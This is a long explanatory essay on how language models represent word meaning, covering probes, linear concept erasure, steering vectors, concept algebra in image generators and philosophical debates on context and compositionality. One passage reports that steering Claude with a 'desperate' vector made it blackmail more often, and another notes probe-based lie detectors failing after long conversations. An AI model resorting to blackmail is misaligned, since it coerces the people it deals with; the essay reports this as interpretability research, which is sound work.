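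In the consciousness questions, "you" may also refer to something different by the end. Just as the truth of "I conquered Gaul" depends on who says it, the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" may depend on whether "you" means the model or the character it is playing. "Yes" could be true of the character and false of the model. In that case, the claim the model is judging has changed, but the concept of truth and its direction have not. This doesn't explain a flip on questions about chakras themselves.

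Steering provides the best evidence that context changes what a direction does. If adding a vector makes "yes" more likely in one conversation and less likely in another, the later layers use it differently in each. But this vector is not the one whose readings flipped, and its effect reversed in only one of the two conversations. A direction could also mean the same thing whenever a probe reads it, yet have different effects when added to the model's activations, so the steering result does not establish what the probe detects.

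Either explanation is a problem for anyone who uses a probe as a lie detector. A probe that works on short questions may label false statements as true after a long conversation, and good performance on general facts does not rule this out.

### Irony

Irony would be an ideal test because the words can stay the same. "What lovely weather" is sincere in sunshine and ironic in a storm. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes sarcasm as wording that seems positive but has a negative intent. The value along a valence direction at "lovely" should be positive in both contexts if it follows the word, and differ between them if it follows the speaker's meaning.

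No study seems to have made this comparison with a model's internal vectors. The closest work, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), uses linear probes to study how models represent whether a question is rhetorical. A rhetorical question also does something other than what its form suggests, but it needn't reverse the valence of any word. As with irony, the speaker in the opposite-day prompt says the reverse of what is true, but an explicit instruction establishes this in advance, while an ironic speaker usually leaves it to be inferred.

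While searching for lasting emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. A model can therefore represent a mismatch between the situation and what someone expresses. This might also help it recognise irony, although hiding an emotion is different from making an ironic remark.

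Most other research on irony examines only models' answers. The sarcasm study above, for example, uses separate language-model agents to judge the literal meaning, the context, what would normally be expected and the speaker's intention, then combines their judgments. Even a perfect score would not show whether the vector at "lovely" had changed, because the system could keep the literal valence and correct for it later.

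### Slurs used within the targeted group

The relevant context for a slur is often who is speaking. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) explains that a slur picks out a group and expresses an attitude towards it. Some members of the group reclaim the word and use it among themselves with pride or affection. The word still picks out the same group, but the attitude changes, so reclaimed slurs would be a good test of whether a model can separate denotation from connotation.

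Here too, no study seems to compare the internal representations of the two uses. Studies of outputs suggest that models have trouble telling them apart. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts with slurs that target Black people, LGBTQ people or women, and asked members of each group to judge them. Except for the slur against women, Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, agreed better with people's judgments of what to report when those people assumed that the author was outside their group.

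In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on these posts. None reliably agreed with the community's judgment about whether a use was reclaimed or derogatory, and all did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of the two uses to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, are old, so current ones may do better.

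The annotators' labels are also an uncertain standard for judging the models, because the annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQ people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The models did worst on the slur against Black people, where agreement was lowest.

The annotators also had information that the models may have lacked. They assumed that the author belonged to the group when they judged whether a use was reclaimed, while the models' basic prompt contained only the post and a description of the task. If nothing in a post reveals who wrote it, no method of combining word meanings can recover the author's attitude from the text. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to supply this context. They trained a model to predict whether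 an author belonged to the LGBTQ community, then used its representations to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. Their system was about as accurate as a standard classifier, possibly because it could only guess at an author's identity.

A better test would be to give a model the same post after two descriptions of its author, one saying that the author belongs to the group the slur targets and one saying that they don't, and compare the vectors at the slur. The 171 emotions in the Anthropic study include "contemptuous" and "hateful", so suitable directions may already exist. If the readings on those directions were lower when the author belonged to the group, while a probe could still identify which group the word refers to, context would have changed the attitude but not the denotation.

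## Adding and removing directions inside a model

A probe can detect a concept in a model's vectors even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether the model uses the concept, researchers have to change the vector and see how the output changes. The two tests can give different results, as they did for part of speech (such as noun or verb) in BERT. Linear probes for it work best on the early layers, but when *LEACE* (2023) removed this information from one layer at a time, BERT's predictions changed only mildly until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11. BERT may still use the early information, because the method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may recover the part of speech from what remains.

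### Adding a direction and projecting one out

To add a concept, researchers add a multiple of its direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

A negative coefficient α subtracts the concept. To remove a concept completely, they usually project out its direction u, which has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Projecting out a direction u removes however much of u the activation contains. In the toy space of royalty and gender, subtracting 3 units of "male" makes "king" neutral, but it would also make a neutral word such as "throne" female. Projecting out gender sets the gender component of both words to zero.

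Adding or removing a concept's direction also affects other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Suppose that "beautiful" has the direction u = (1, 0) and "soft" has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Projecting u out of w leaves (0, 0.8), whose squared length is 0.64, so removing "beautiful" also removes 36% of the squared length of "soft". In general, the share removed is the square of the cosine similarity. The same overlap causes spillover between semantic axes.

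*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that overlapping directions don't interfere in practice if the two features are never active together. But if researchers project the "beautiful" direction out of every text, they also shrink "soft", which overlaps with it, even in texts where nothing is beautiful.

Researchers could remove "beautiful" without changing "soft" by measuring "beautiful" with a different vector from the one they subtract. The readout vector r = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with u, the direction for "beautiful", and 0 with w, the direction for "soft", so h − (h · r)u removes u and leaves w intact. But this works only for concepts the researchers know about in advance.

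### Removing gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, named their paper after an analogy that word2vec vectors had produced. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as she–he and daughter–son, and used the main direction of these differences as the gender direction. They then changed the vectors in two steps:

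1. Project the gender direction out of every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and rescale the result to length 1.
2. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

The researchers acknowledge that making the pair match in the second step loses a difference between the two words, since "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

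The first step leaves much of the gender association in place. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations, excluding words gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort their new vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the change. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original association for about 89% of 4,000 others. Projection barely changes the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist", so words with the same association stay close together even when none of them is closer to "she" than to "he".

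Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore used classifiers to find the gender directions. They trained a linear classifier to predict a word's gender association, projected out the direction it used, and repeated this on the resulting vectors. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, linear accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Removing ten learned directions reduced linear accuracy to 54%, while removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs such as she–he reduced it only to 81%.

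*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the average vectors of the two groups, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and disturbed the neighbours of other words less. The number of rounds was thus partly a product of the method, so it does not show that gender occupies dozens of directions.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining association is worth removing. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" may still have many neighbours with male associations simply because it is close to other scientific professions. Removing that similarity would damage the meaning of "chemist".

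### What perfect linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, its method is equivalent to

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ describes how their entries vary together. As in the example of "beautiful" and "soft", the vector that measures the concept, Σ⁻¹δ, generally differs from the one the method subtracts. Among all edits of this linear type that meet the guarantee, this one changes the vectors least on average.

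The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. If all male words are at 0 on some axis and female words are split equally between −1 and 1, both groups average 0. A linear classifier can't use the axis, but the rule "more than 0.5 from zero" identifies every female word. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every such rule without damaging the rest of the vector is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

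They also erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between its success rates for women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

A theorem about correlated concepts may help to explain such results. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a sensitive attribute and a task that each have two values. If the two are correlated, erasing the attribute over the whole population must either destroy all linear information about the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among cases with the same task label. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the reverse for men, and that an erased vector has these values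 on one axis:

| | Nurse | Surgeon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Women and men have equal averages on this axis, so it passes the test for linear erasure, but among nurses it separates men from women perfectly. He and colleagues tested their methods on images, but the proof also applies to word vectors. For example, if most words about crime are negative, removing negativity from the whole vocabulary either loses the linear distinction between crime and other topics or leaves negative crime words distinguishable from other crime words.

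Erasing a concept also shows whether a model depends on it, if the edit is precise. *LEACE* removed part of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no effect. A cruder method raised the error to 3.24, so a study using only that method would have overstated how much the model relies on part of speech.

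### Love minus hate

Alexander Turner and colleagues popularised steering with simple differences between activations in 2023. They ran GPT-2 XL on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added five times the result while the model continued the text "I hate you because". In one example, the continuation described the person as wonderful.

The subtraction may do several things at once, as ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, explains:

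- It removes the average activation, which is far from zero. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all promoted "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After ojorgensen subtracted the average, the fantasy vector promoted "Elven" and the science fiction vector promoted "interstellar".
- It removes what the two texts share. Subtracting the vector for stories in general from the one for sports stories left a vector that promoted "scoreboard" and "Wembley".
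- It adds the negative of the second concept. If love and hate have separate directions, the result means both more love and less hate.

The vector "Love" minus "Hate" is therefore not simply the meaning of "love", and if adding it makes the model's continuation friendlier, that doesn't show which part of the vector caused the change.

### Concept algebra in image generators

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, replace a concept instead of adding or subtracting it. They worked with Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image that fits a prompt. At each step, the model computes a vector called the score, which points towards images that are more probable given the prompt. Wang and colleagues edit it as follows:

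s′ = (I − P) s(original prompt) + P s(new prompt)

The matrix P keeps only the part of the score that concerns the chosen concept, and I − P keeps the rest. The difference between the scores for "a man" and "a woman" was used to find P for sex.

The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produced men. Replacing the sex part of its score with that of "a person" produced both men and women. In a test of 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting, ten raters preferred the images made by replacement 48% of the time. They preferred those made by adding the score for the style 16% of the time and those from an ordinary prompt 16% of the time, and rejected all three images in the rest. In one example, subtracting the score for "male" from a portrait of a king left him male, while replacing the sex part with that of "female" changed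 his sex.

The direction for sex that Wang and colleagues took from a buck and a doe failed to turn a portrait of a nurse into one of a man. Male deer have antlers and male humans don't, so sex and species are not causally separable in images. Even the successful edits don't show that the model has a single direction for "male", because the method recomputes P for each noisy image.

### Steering that works only on average

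In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 personality traits, attitudes and other behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering helped on average, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Steering was more reliable when the difference vectors of the training examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose half the examples have the difference vector (4, 1) and the other half (−2, 1). The average, (1, 1), has a dot product of 5 with the first vector but −1 with the second, so adding it moves the second half of the examples slightly the wrong way. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests that a single direction is too simple for behaviours whose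 difference vectors vary this much. But the vectors could also vary because the examples were poorly chosen.

A vector that works may not be *the* direction for a concept. Braun and colleagues made several vectors for each behaviour by wording the training prompts differently. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that accidental biases contribute substantially to a vector's effect on individual inputs. For example, if the cheerful answers in the training data usually begin with "Yes", the vector may promote "Yes" as well as cheerfulness.

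The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common type of failure involved prompts whose activations already pointed against the steering direction. Earlier conversation can also reverse a vector's effect, as it did in Gemma after a conversation about chakras.

### What a negative coefficient produces

A negative coefficient turns "Love" minus "Hate" into "Hate" minus "Love", so it should make the text more hateful. The result is less obvious for a vector that represents only one concept, such as grief, because reducing grief is not the same as adding joy.

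*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) suggests a reason for the difference. The features for a desired quality, such as praise, were closely related, while the features to avoid were varied and included crime and humour. Suppressing too many of the features to avoid may remove patterns that the model needs to produce coherent text.

Negative steering doesn't always do more damage than positive steering. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), negative coefficients for personality traits made the text of Qwen2.5-7B more neutral before it became incoherent. Positive coefficients made the text incoherent sooner, and its coherence declined more steeply.

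The sign also matters at low strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that some small positive additions improved Gemma-2-2B's scores on a general knowledge test, and that reversing the sign eliminated these gains or turned them into losses. A generic disturbance would probably have had similar effects with either sign.

An opposite may be harder to reach because the model rarely produces it. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) describes a model trained with a control signal for sentiment, which succeeded 98% of the time for positive text and 88% for negative text. Without the signal, the model gave "Good" a probability of 91% and "Bad" only 3%, so the negative setting had to shift the probabilities much further. But the model was trained to respond to both settings, so the result doesn't show that subtracting an ordinary concept vector would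 work as well.

### Adding several concepts

If concepts combine by addition, adding two vectors should produce text with both qualities at nearly full strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering two traits at once reduced their expression by at least 15% with every method tested. Many outputs were somewhat incoherent, and one trait often dominated the other.

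Part of the problem may be that adding two vectors changes the activations too much. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) found that vectors for mathematical concepts had the intended effect on a 32-billion-parameter model's activations only at 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. Above that range, the text became incoherent. Two vectors that work separately could therefore be too strong together. For example, two vectors of length 0.4 on this scale have a sum of length 0.57 if they are at right angles, and a longer one if they point in similar directions.

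*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) combined vectors for two or three concepts, such as piano, a female voice and a slower tempo, in a music generator. Steering only selected layers worked better than steering all of them, which suggests that side effects accumulate from layer to layer.

Another approach replaces addition with logical operations. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents each concept by a matrix that keeps a whole group of directions, and defines AND, OR and NOT for these matrices. But AND keeps only the directions that two concepts share. Political leaning and sentiment share few, so combining them with AND leaves little, although a sentence can be both left-wing and cheerful. For such independent concepts, addition seems closer to what "and" means.

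Gangloff also tested whether a concept's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for the parts of its definition, such as "semigroup" and "identity element" for "monoid". For 14 mathematical structures, the best such sum explained only about 20% of the concept's vector, compared with 12–17% for random concepts. The sample is small, but exact definitions should be a favourable case for addition.

### Success through an unused pathway

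An intervention can produce the expected output without using the mechanism that normally produces it. Suppose the activation at some word in a film review has two entries. The first is 1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, but no later layer uses it because the model gets the sentiment from another word. The second is 0 in all ordinary text, but if it rose to 1, a later layer would predict praise.

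Adding (1, 1) to the activation for a negative review, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1), and the model predicts praise. The prediction changes because of the second entry, which stays at 0 in ordinary text. The first entry contains the sentiment but has no effect on the prediction. The direction (1, 1) still seems to pass every test, because its readings separate positive from negative reviews and adding it changes the prediction as expected. Projecting out the direction can mislead in the same way, because it changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and so disturbs the second entry.

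Researchers can look for this problem by changing each part of the direction separately and checking whether the altered activation resembles any the model produces on its own. In the example, changing only the first entry has no effect, and (0, 1) is unlike the activation for any real review.

Gangloff found that the direction that best produces a word can differ greatly from the one that detects its concept. For each concept, he estimated the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. The average cosine similarity between this "writing vector" and the ordinary concept vector was only 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions, and typically 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts. Adding the writing vector typically promoted the name more than any other token, but the vector detected the concept only weakly when used as a probe.

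A vector that fills a story with the word "joy" may only promote that word, without making the model represent any character as joyful. Changes in what a character does are better evidence that the vector affects such representations. For example, adding the "desperate" vector made Claude blackmail more often, and promoting words such as "bankrupt" would not obviously have that effect. The effect was large even when the added vector was about 5% as long as a typical activation, so it is less likely to depend on activations unlike any the model normally produces.

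## Philosophical arguments about context and word meaning

A fixed direction for "green" makes sense only if the word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Philosophers of language have argued for decades about whether ordinary words do this, relying mostly on judgments about invented conversations.

### The painted leaves

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Charles Travis. Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them and says that the leaves are green now. Her statement seems true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia offers hers and says again that the leaves are green, but this time her statement seems false.

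The leaves are the same on both occasions, and "green" has its ordinary meaning. If the sentence's meaning and the facts alone determined whether it is true, the two judgments should agree. Travis concludes that the meaning of a sentence limits what a speaker can say with it but doesn't determine when it is true. He makes the same point with "There's milk in the refrigerator", said of a refrigerator containing only a puddle of milk. The sentence seems false as a reply to someone who wants milk for his coffee, and true as a complaint to someone who has just cleaned the refrigerator.

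Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, gives several reasons to distrust such judgments. Travis tells his readers what to conclude, shows them both occasions side by side, and changes the wording, since Pia says "now" only the first time. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla found that reversing the comment that told people the answer to another philosopher's example reversed their judgments about it. But when they retested Travis's cases without comments, in random order and with matched wording, people still tended to agree with him about colour, milk and weight. Similar cases about the word "know" had weaker effects, which disappeared when people saw such a case for the first time.

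The effect is also less clear-cut than Travis's own verdicts. In *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz asked 431 people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that Pia's statement was true. The average fell from mild agreement (3.63) when a friend wanted the leaves for a stage set to mild disagreement (2.52) when she wanted them for chemistry, but individual answers varied widely. An earlier study by Ziółkowski tested four colour cases and found a shift only for the leaves.

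### What the occasion changes

Jason Stanley traces such shifts to hidden variables in the sentence. The meaning of "I" is a rule for picking out the speaker. Similarly, "green" could contain an unspoken slot for the respect in which something has to be green, such as its surface or its natural colour. The philosopher François Recanati calls filling such a slot "saturation". Vicente (2012), in *On Travis cases*, objects that many kinds of word, including verbs, would need hidden slots for this account to cover all the data.

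Emma Borg defends semantic minimalism, as do Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore. On this view, Pia's sentence has the same minimal content both times and is true if and only if the leaves are green, but she gets across something different each time she says it. In *Liberating Content*, Cappelen and Lepore accuse their opponents of confusing the content of a sentence with the content of the speech act. Borg also distinguishes knowing what would make a sentence true from knowing whether the leaves in front of you meet that condition. But minimal content doesn't explain why we judge the two utterances differently, and Vicente calls such truth conditions arbitrary or flat.

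Recanati's own explanation is modulation, in which a word's contribution changes even though its fixed meaning does not require it to. On his view, "green" needs no slot, because listeners adjust its meaning whenever the situation makes another reading more sensible. Radical contextualists go further and hold that a word's fixed meaning always needs adjustment, because it is never the right kind of thing to be part of what someone says.

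The most extreme position, which Recanati calls meaning eliminativism, is that words have no fixed meanings. Agustín Rayo proposes that each word comes with a "grab-bag" of memories, mental images and facts, which listeners use to work out what the speaker means. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman developed a model of language comprehension without a mental dictionary.

Vicente attributes the shift to the noun. In his view, "leaves" has a rich meaning that covers both how leaves look and what they are by nature, and the occasion determines which of the two "green" describes. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz tested a simple version of this idea by removing the noun, so that Pia says only "These are green." The averages were 3.78 for the stage set and 2.36 for chemistry, so the shift occurred even without the word "leaves" in her sentence. However, participants had just read about leaves and may have supplied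 the noun themselves.

These positions lead to different expectations about word embeddings. If Stanley is right, the embedding of "green" should contain a component that causes the model to use context to determine the relevant respect in which something is green. Modulation requires no such component. If eliminativism is right, the embedding could merely identify the word.

### Tests for context sensitivity

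Cappelen and Lepore think that only a small set of expressions, such as "I", "here" and "now", really change their content with context. They propose three tests, which Leslie (2007), in *Moderately Sensitive Semantics*, sets out and criticises:

- *False utterances.* For a context-sensitive sentence, it can be true that other people's utterances of it are false even though the sentence is true as the speaker uses it now. A woman can truly say that there are false utterances of "I am female" even though she is female.
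- *Reports.* A context-sensitive word usually blocks word-for-word reports. If Bill says "I am male", Mary cannot report that Bill said that I am male.
- *Collection.* Two true statements with a context-sensitive word can't automatically be merged. If "John left yesterday" and "Bill left yesterday" were true on different days, it does not follow that John and Bill left yesterday.

Cappelen and Lepore argue that if Nina says "John is ready" about an exam, people in a café who are discussing something else can correctly report that Nina said that John is ready. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that "ready" isn't context-sensitive, and in *A Tall Tale* they accept the same conclusion for adjectives such as "tall".

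Leslie replies that "ready" and "tall" pass the test of false utterances. Tom is tall, at 6 feet 3 inches, but when he phones from a basketball court where the other players are nearly seven feet, he correctly says that he isn't tall. "Enough", "every" and "it's raining" also pass, but "red" and "weighs 80 kg" do not. "Tall for a pregnant giraffe that is standing up straight" fails too. Cappelen and Lepore had used that phrase to argue that anyone who admits more context-sensitive expressions will have no principled place to stop. Leslie's results suggest that there are more context-sensitive words than Cappelen and Lepore allow but far fewer than Travis claims.

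Leslie's evidence was an informal poll, and it conflicts with Hansen and Chemla's experiment, where judgments about both colour and weight shifted. One possible reason is that her poll used bare sentences about something red, while the experiment gave people a purpose, such as chemistry or decoration. If the purpose causes the shift, a test that doesn't give one won't detect the shift.

John Hawthorne raised a different problem for the reports test. If Ernie, in New York, says that a nearby restaurant is good, someone in Birmingham can report that Ernie said that a nearby restaurant is good. By this test, "nearby" is not context-sensitive, although it obviously is. Cappelen and Lepore answer that the report makes Ernie's location salient, so the relevant part of the context has not changed. But Leslie gives examples in which "ready" follows the same pattern. If John said last night that he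 was ready for dinner, his adviser can't tell a hiring committee that John said he was ready, because the committee will think he meant the interview. A successful report may therefore show only that the listener is interpreting the word in the original speaker's context. Wieland's *Context Sensitivity and Indirect Reports* also uses Cappelen and Lepore's own test to argue that context sensitivity is much more widespread than they accept.

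If Leslie is right about "tall", a model that represents tallness correctly should give Tom a lower reading when the conversation turns to basketball players. A direction that measures only height would give the same reading as before, so it would not capture what the speaker means.

### Which theory does a transformer implement?

Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, compares these theories with the way a transformer processes words. His argument has three steps:

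1. Assume that a transformer interprets a text by giving each word a contextual representation.
2. Attention changes the vector of practically every word, and nothing in the token embedding has to call for the change. It is therefore modulation, not saturation.
3. The token embedding is still a standing meaning. It contains semantic information, and it is a list of the same length as the contextual representation, so it has the right format to be part of what a speaker says.

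The second step is close to Recanati's view. The third is closer to minimalism and counts against radical contextualism. Grindrod concludes that transformers implement a new theory in which words have full standing meanings but almost never contribute them unchanged. This could also answer Cappelen and Lepore's argument that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true, since a system that works nearly as radical contextualism describes can at least produce long stretches of coherent text.

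There is good evidence that token embeddings contain semantic information. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "dog" and "cattle", while those of "rock" include both "stone" and "punk". In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the token embeddings of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, into 200 clusters and checked whether human ratings of the words in each cluster differed from what random selection would produce. Ratings of valence, or how pleasant a word is, differed in 27 clusters, and ratings of concreteness differed in 60. In a cluster with words such as "horrible" and "disgusting", 79% of the rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18% of all rated words.

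Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that meaning eliminativism is false of language models. The clusters rule out the idea that token embeddings are arbitrary labels, but they don't show how much of the information in the embeddings the later layers use. Measuring that would require an intervention.

The second step is less secure. Attention changes every vector even in a transformer with random weights, which interprets nothing, so a changed vector is not enough evidence of a changed meaning. The architecture also probably cannot settle whether a change is modulation or saturation. A word's query depends on its own vector, so training could give "she" an embedding that produces a query matching earlier mentions of a woman, which would be much like filling a slot. Grindrod is right that nothing in the design requires such a component, but a trained model may have it for some words and not for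 others. Researchers would have to examine the learned weights to find out.

The argument that embeddings and contextual representations share a format has a similar gap. The numbers in two lists of 768 can encode information in entirely different ways, just as three numbers can give a colour or a location. One could test for a shared format by checking whether a concept direction taken from the token embeddings still works in later layers of the same model. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test this, because they built separate axes for embeddings and contextual representations.

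The argument depends on the assumption that contextual representations are interpretations. In support, Grindrod cites Nair and colleagues, who found that the distance between BERT's average vectors for two senses of a word correlates with how closely related people consider the senses. But these vectors also contain much besides a word's meaning. As Grindrod notes, the vectors for "Birds fly" change if the previous sentence is "London is the capital of France", although the meaning of "Birds fly" stays the same. In models that read from left to right, the vector at a word also has to help predict the next one. The vector may contain an interpretation of the word, but the argument needs a way to separate it from the rest.

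Grindrod allows for a weaker reading, in which a language model is only a scientific model of an interpreter. On this reading, it can show how meaning and context might interact, but not that people, or even the model itself, understand words this way.

### Similar positions in different spaces

An older dispute concerns whether a position in a space can be a meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a neural network's activations, and that two people share a concept if it has similar positions in their networks. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that positions are comparable only if the dimensions are the same. The point (5, 3) means "king" if the dimensions are royalty and maleness, but something else if they are size and danger. Matching the dimensions of two networks requires already knowing which dimensions have the same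 meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Churchland's later reply drew on a method from Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, which needs no matching of dimensions. It gives two networks the same inputs, measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, and compares the two sets of distances. Here is an invented example:

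| Input | Network A, two units | Network B, three units |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| orange | (3, 0) | (1, 4, 1) |
| blue | (0, 4) | (1, 1, 5) |

In both networks, the distance from red to orange is 3, from red to blue is 4, and from orange to blue is 5. The networks arrange the colours identically even though they have different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell found that real networks trained on the same categorisation task also had similar arrangements.

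This answers the objection that no comparison is possible, but the method needs inputs that both networks receive, and we can't tell from the distances alone what the points mean. The distances can also depend on arbitrary scaling, the same difficulty that Park and colleagues raised about angles in language models.

Fodor and Lepore also raised the collateral information problem, which *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* counts as part of a powerful attack on Churchland. The problem is that a word's position in the space reflects both what the word means and what someone believes about the thing. For someone who has been bitten, "dog" may lie close to "danger", although the word means the same to that person as to everyone else. Word vectors have the same problem. Grindrod and Grindrod found a cluster of politicians' names, which they say is arguably united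 by a fact about the world rather than by the meaning of the names.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similarity would be of little use even if it were measurable. "Brown dog" and "brown cat" have predictable meanings because "brown" contributes the same thing to both, and a merely similar contribution would not be enough. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. "Leopard" is similar in meaning to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. Yet nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar in meaning to "cat".

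This argument has less force within a single language model, where the token embedding of "brown" is the same at every occurrence. Composition can start from identical parts, and similarity is needed only to compare one model or person with another. The objection does apply to contextual representations, since the vectors at "brown" in two sentences are merely similar. Fodor and Lepore also point out that things are always similar in some particular respect, and that it matters which one. For example, two landscapes can look very similar even though only one has a tiger in it. A concept direction is an attempt to specify the respect in which two vectors are similar.

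### Pet fish

Fodor and Lepore used "pet fish" to argue that concepts can't be prototypes, meaning summaries of typical examples. A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is a typical pet fish. This is hard to explain if the prototype of the phrase depends only on the prototypes of its words. The example goes back to 1981, when the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith discussed it.

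Vector addition can handle this part of the problem. Suppose that three dimensions represent living in a home, in water and in a glass bowl. "Pet" is (9, 1, 1), "fish" is (1, 9, 1), and "guppy" is (8, 9, 9). The cosine similarity of "guppy" is 0.66 with "pet" and 0.72 with "fish", but 0.88 with their sum, (10, 10, 2).

The bowl is harder to get from a sum. People expect a pet fish to live in a bowl or tank, but few pets and few fish do, so the sum has only 2 on that dimension. People expect the bowl because they know how fish are kept. Fodor and Lepore conclude that prototypes don't compose. They argue that concepts do, because someone who understands "pet" and "fish" can understand "pet fish" without knowing anything about guppies, and so prototypes can't be concepts. One can reply that a prototype is only one part of a concept, and that the part which determines what a word applies to does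 compose, since "pet fish" applies to exactly those things that are both pets and fish.

A language model can supply the bowl too, because its layers contain knowledge from training in addition to what is in the two words' embeddings. But if the rule for combining words can use separate knowledge about each phrase, it could produce the right result for any phrase, including "hot dog". It is then unclear what the claim that meanings compose rules out.

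### When any meanings can be compositional

Wlodek Zadrozny turned this worry into a theorem in 1994. Let m be any assignment of meanings to strings of words, however irregular. Zadrozny proved that there is a new assignment μ such that, for all strings s and t,

μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

Here s·t is s followed by t. By the first equation, the new meaning of a whole comes from applying the new meaning of one part to that of the other, so μ is compositional. By the second, the old meaning of any string can be recovered from its new one. In this sense, one can make any language compositional.

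Dag Westerståhl objected in 1998 that the theorem is about the new meanings and doesn't show that the old ones were compositional. A simpler construction also makes the new meanings compositional, by pairing each expression with its old meaning and treating the pair as its new meaning. The new meaning of "hot" then contains the word "hot", and that of "dog" contains "dog", so a lookup table can go from the two to "sausage in a bun", but this doesn't explain how "hot dog" gets its meaning.

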